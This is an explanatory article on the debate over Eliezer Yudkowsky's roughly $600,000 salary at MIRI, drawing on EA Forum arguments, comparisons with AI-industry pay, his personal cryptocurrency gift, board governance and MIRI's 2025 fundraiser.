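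MIRI did not say who compiled the salary comparisons that went to the board. If the chief executive's staff did, they were preparing evidence about the pay of the chair of the board above them. An outside consultant would have avoided that problem, but the return does not show whether MIRI used one for Yudkowsky's pay.

MIRI did not explain the 2023 raise in its 2024 return or its 2025 fundraising appeal, and Yudkowsky did not explain it when he joined an argument about his salary in February 2026. Without an explanation from either, outsiders have argued mostly from what other organisations pay.

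### Comparisons with pay elsewhere in AI

Much of the argument took place on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, in the comments on an essay about another subject. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for relying on parables instead of evidence. The three had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Vasco Grilo reposted the essay on the forum on January 27, 2026, and the next day Nick Laing objected that people with such a business were hard to trust on the subject.

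Yarrow Bouchard answered that this logic "cuts both ways", since MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 and Soares $235,000. Bouchard argued that if they announced that the risk of human extinction was very low, donors would probably stop giving and both men would lose their jobs. Bouchard also thought their experience would not transfer to other work.

Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, replied on January 29 that neither salary was large for the AI industry. Kwa cited pay on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from the company's models, and at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

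| Job | Yearly cash pay | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky at MIRI, 2024 | $599,970 | none |
| Preparedness researcher at OpenAI, starting pay | $310,000 to $460,000 | "probably another $500K" |
| Senior researcher or engineer at METR | up to $450,000 | none |

In cash, Yudkowsky earned 30% more than the top of the OpenAI range and a third more than the top of METR's. The OpenAI job pays more only if equity is included, which brings the total to $810,000 to $960,000, and more than half of that is Kwa's rough estimate of the equity's value. Shares can lose value, and employees can't always sell them when they want to. But a charity has no shares to offer, so it would have to make up some of that value in cash to compete for the same people.

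METR is the closer comparison because it is also a nonprofit working on AI risk. Kwa argued that someone with 20 years of experience might rank above METR's senior grade and a nonprofit could reasonably pay such a person $600,000 or more. That is plausible, but Kwa gave no example of a nonprofit that did. A critic who reviewed the 2024 returns of related charities reported a top salary of $340,000 at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley charity with close historical ties to MIRI.

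Research salaries may also be the wrong comparison. The 2024 return lists Yudkowsky as chair and head researcher, but MIRI (2025), in its fundraising appeal, counted him and Soares among the roughly seven full-time members of its communications team. If he now works mainly as a writer and public speaker, an AI company's offer to a researcher is weak evidence of what MIRI should pay him.

A forum user called RobertM thought Yudkowsky's market value as a communicator was well above his salary, but admitted that this was harder to demonstrate than Soares's value as a programmer. The book is mixed evidence. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and the authors' interviews and other appearances have had millions of views. But MIRI said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, and that the authors expected to make nothing from it unless it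 did dramatically better than they hoped. Yudkowsky can clearly reach a large audience, but it is less clear that anyone would pay him $600,000 a year to do so.

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, guessed that Yudkowsky could find work unrelated to AI risk at that salary if he searched "even moderately hard". Barnett had just compared Yudkowsky's methods to theology, so this was a notable concession. But he didn't say what the work would be, and he was also defending himself against the charge that money shapes people's views on AI.

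Other commenters rejected the comparison with AI industry pay. Kwa had mentioned earning close to Soares's salary as "basically an unproductive intern", and David T answered that very few organisations could pay interns at a rate above $200,000 a year. David T considered MIRI's salaries very high compared with almost any other quasi-academic research job, especially one that people think of as altruistic. Ben Stevenson agreed that Yudkowsky could probably earn a similar amount elsewhere but still thought the salary was out of line.

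The law is closer to Kwa's position, since a board may consider what companies pay for similar work. Donors can apply a stricter test, because they can give elsewhere or ask what else MIRI could do with the money. MIRI's 2026 budget included roughly $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff. MIRI was unsure, partly because of limited funds, whether it would hire one or two more people for communications or many more. Yudkowsky's pay and benefits rose by about $414,000 between 2022 and 2024, enough to employ two or three people at MIRI's average cost per employee.

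To a donor who thinks this way, the raise was worthwhile if it kept Yudkowsky from leaving or made his work considerably more valuable. There is little public evidence of either. An AI company might be willing to hire him, but he believes such companies are on course to kill everyone. As one critic pointed out, it shouldn't take a large salary to stop him from joining them.

### Does he have a financial stake in predicting disaster?

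Offers from AI companies are more relevant to Bouchard's charge, which concerns what Yudkowsky would lose by changing his mind. If he came to believe that advanced AI was safe, he would no longer have a moral reason to turn those companies down, and they might value such a prominent convert. Kwa thought Yudkowsky could also do useful theoretical work, despite having a "somewhat weird skillset". Another commenter, Guy Raveh, doubted that any of Yudkowsky's or Soares's work was transferable.

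Soares has less at stake. He was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI, and RobertM thought Soares could return to industry after a few weeks of study and earn more than he does at MIRI.

Kwa also questioned whether donors would leave. If Yudkowsky decided that extinction was unlikely and turned to a subtler problem, such as whether AIs would respect human rights a million years from now, people who shared his outlook would probably keep giving. MIRI might even gain donors by moving closer to mainstream opinion. This argument is reasonable for a moderate change of mind, but weaker if Yudkowsky concluded that there was no serious danger, because MIRI asked donors in 2025 to help stop the race to superintelligence.

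Money is unlikely to have produced Yudkowsky's views. Bouchard dated them to around 2005, when SIAI was a tiny charity, and the raise came in 2023. The raise could still give him more reason to keep them. Bouchard did not claim that this had happened, and later explained that the point of mentioning the salaries was to show how easily people can make such accusations against anyone they disagree with.

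The salary can also hurt MIRI without affecting what Yudkowsky believes. The commenter paul_dfr worried that people who might otherwise support AI safety would trust Yudkowsky less once they heard the figure, and thought this harm probably outweighed any benefit of making him financially independent.

The discussion under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* gives this some support. Laing, who had defended some of the book's evidence, was "mind blown" by the salary and thought it left Yudkowsky open to criticism. Bouchard later regretted that only one comment had addressed the essay's substance while so many were about money. Yudkowsky's pay was not the only cause, since the argument about money began with Mechanize's profits. But MIRI's main work is now persuading the public, and a salary that distracts people from its message makes that work harder.

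### The cryptocurrency gift

On January 29, Michael Dickens said he believed a donor had specifically asked for Yudkowsky to be paid $600,000, so that he would be rich enough to say AI risk was not a big deal and close MIRI without getting into financial difficulty.

Grilo replied that someone as worried about AI as Yudkowsky should spend nearly all of his pay above Soares's $235,000 on reducing the risk. Dickens thought this would be unfair to a donor who had chosen to use about $1 million this way, though Dickens doubted it was the best use of the money. Grilo answered that Yudkowsky could tell the donor beforehand that he would give the excess away. If the donor insisted that Yudkowsky spend it on himself, Grilo added, Yudkowsky could turn the money down, provided he thought the donor would then fund something more useful. Laing agreed completely.

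Yudkowsky corrected the story on February 2, saying that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that had risen in value, and that it had not come through MIRI. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him savings after years of low pay, so that he would feel freer to say what he thought or change his mind. Dickens then added a note to the original comment acknowledging that the gift was separate from the salary.

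This correction removed the only specific explanation offered in the discussion for the salary, and also Dickens's answer to Grilo. Nobody has shown that a donor reserved money for Yudkowsky's pay, so he could presumably ask MIRI for less without letting anyone down. Grilo's objection is therefore harder to answer for the salary than for the gift.

Grilo did not know how Yudkowsky uses his income, and Yudkowsky has no duty to tell the public. His pay averaged about $219,000 a year from 2014 to 2024, which is less than Soares earned in 2024. His recent salary could be defended as making up for lower pay in earlier years, but MIRI has not made that argument.

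The personal gift went to Yudkowsky, not MIRI, but is easy to confuse with cryptocurrency donations to the charity. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes an anonymous investor's donation of digital tokens, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

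Yudkowsky did not say when he received the gift or how much it was worth, so how much freedom it gave him is hard to judge. If it was about $1 million, as Dickens thought, it equals less than two years of his present salary. Savings make it easier to leave a job, but with a salary of $600,000 he would also give up more by leaving.

Yudkowsky offered his own record as further evidence. In 2001 he realised that making AI safe might be a problem in its own right, and he said so to SIAI's main funder, who had been paying the institute to build advanced AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he said publicly that technical research would not solve the problem in time, and MIRI mostly shifted to warning the world. He wrote that if he had to change course a third time, "history suggests that I would not be out of a job."

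The first change is good evidence that he will risk his funding for his beliefs. The second was also a risk, since MIRI still didn't know in 2025 how many of its past funders would support the new work. But both changes were towards greater alarm or urgency about AI, so his history doesn't show what would happen if he decided that the danger was small, which is what Bouchard had asked.

### The charge that MIRI's insiders pay themselves

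A harsher criticism came from a forum whose members regularly mock Yudkowsky and his followers. One of them called MIRI a "gravy train" for a small group of acquaintances who meet occasionally to decide their own pay.

MIRI's return contradicts the claim that they set their own pay. If its account is accurate, Yudkowsky took no part in discussing or voting on his salary, and most of the board is unpaid. Two of the unpaid directors, Borgeson and Evans, also give money to MIRI. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists them among donors who gave about $5,000 or more.

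The critic's argument about close relationships is stronger. Salamon was on SIAI's staff in 2011, and Evans chaired the board before Yudkowsky. The IRS test of independence is mainly about financial ties, so a director can pass it and still find it hard to refuse a founder they have known for years. Yudkowsky's colleagues are still loyal to him when he recuses himself from the vote. If MIRI published the salary comparisons, donors could judge the amount without relying on the directors to be impartial.

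The same critic quoted Yudkowsky's "critical path" defence from 2011 and thought he was earning about $120,000 at the time. Yudkowsky was probably earning closer to $88,200, and his pay did not pass $120,000 until 2016. The mistake understates his later raises, since his pay has risen nearly sevenfold before inflation, not fivefold.

The old defence, that lower pay would leave him less time to work, is also much weaker at the new salary. It was believable when he earned $88,200 in the Bay Area, but there are probably few chores he could pay someone else to do on $600,000 but not on $300,000.

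### What donors asked for in the 2025 fundraiser

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to end the year with $10 million and set a target of $6 million more, which would give it enough for two years of planned spending. Up to $1.6 million of the target was matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The appeal gave a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $5.4 million for staff, but did not list individual salaries.

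A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a version of the appeal on the EA Forum, asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and its budget for the last several years. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least give their general type and the hours spent on them.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI didn't publish complete lists mainly because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects that each had a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying every one. He said this mattered more than secrecy. He compared the arrangement to a salary rather than wages, because a salary is for people who can't prove the value of their work within the hour. He said donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send less of their money to MIRI.

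The reader was not satisfied, and pointed out that other flexible charities still had to answer questions about their successes, failures and costs. Sabien then gave a personal view of MIRI's record, calling the book and an earlier research programme on the theory of intelligent agents clear successes. Sabien thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing", and said that MIRI usually decided whether something was worth doing and then looked for the money.

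Sabien was unusually frank about the failure, and a charity can reasonably take risks that fail. But this approach leaves donors with no good way to judge a large salary, because they can't see the board's salary comparisons and MIRI doesn't offer a full account of what its spending has achieved. They have to trust the directors' judgement or give elsewhere, as Sabien more or less acknowledged.

The fundraiser started slowly. During the campaign, Mueller noted in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the total was only $547,024, about half of it matching money. Mueller wondered why it was so low and why MIRI's staff weren't promoting the fundraiser harder on other platforms. More than two-thirds of the donors' money arrived on or after December 25. MIRI finished with $1.8 million from about 350 donors and the full $1.6 million match. It called the $3.4 million total its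 best fundraiser ever, though this was only 57% of the target. MIRI noted that its strategy had changed since the last fundraiser and that a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have reduced giving.

In June 2026 MIRI announced two much larger gifts: $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor who had offered in January to complete the fundraiser. Neither the shortfall nor these gifts show what donors think of Yudkowsky's salary. The argument on the EA Forum started four weeks after the fundraiser closed, and a donor who thinks a charity overpays its founder may still want to support its work.
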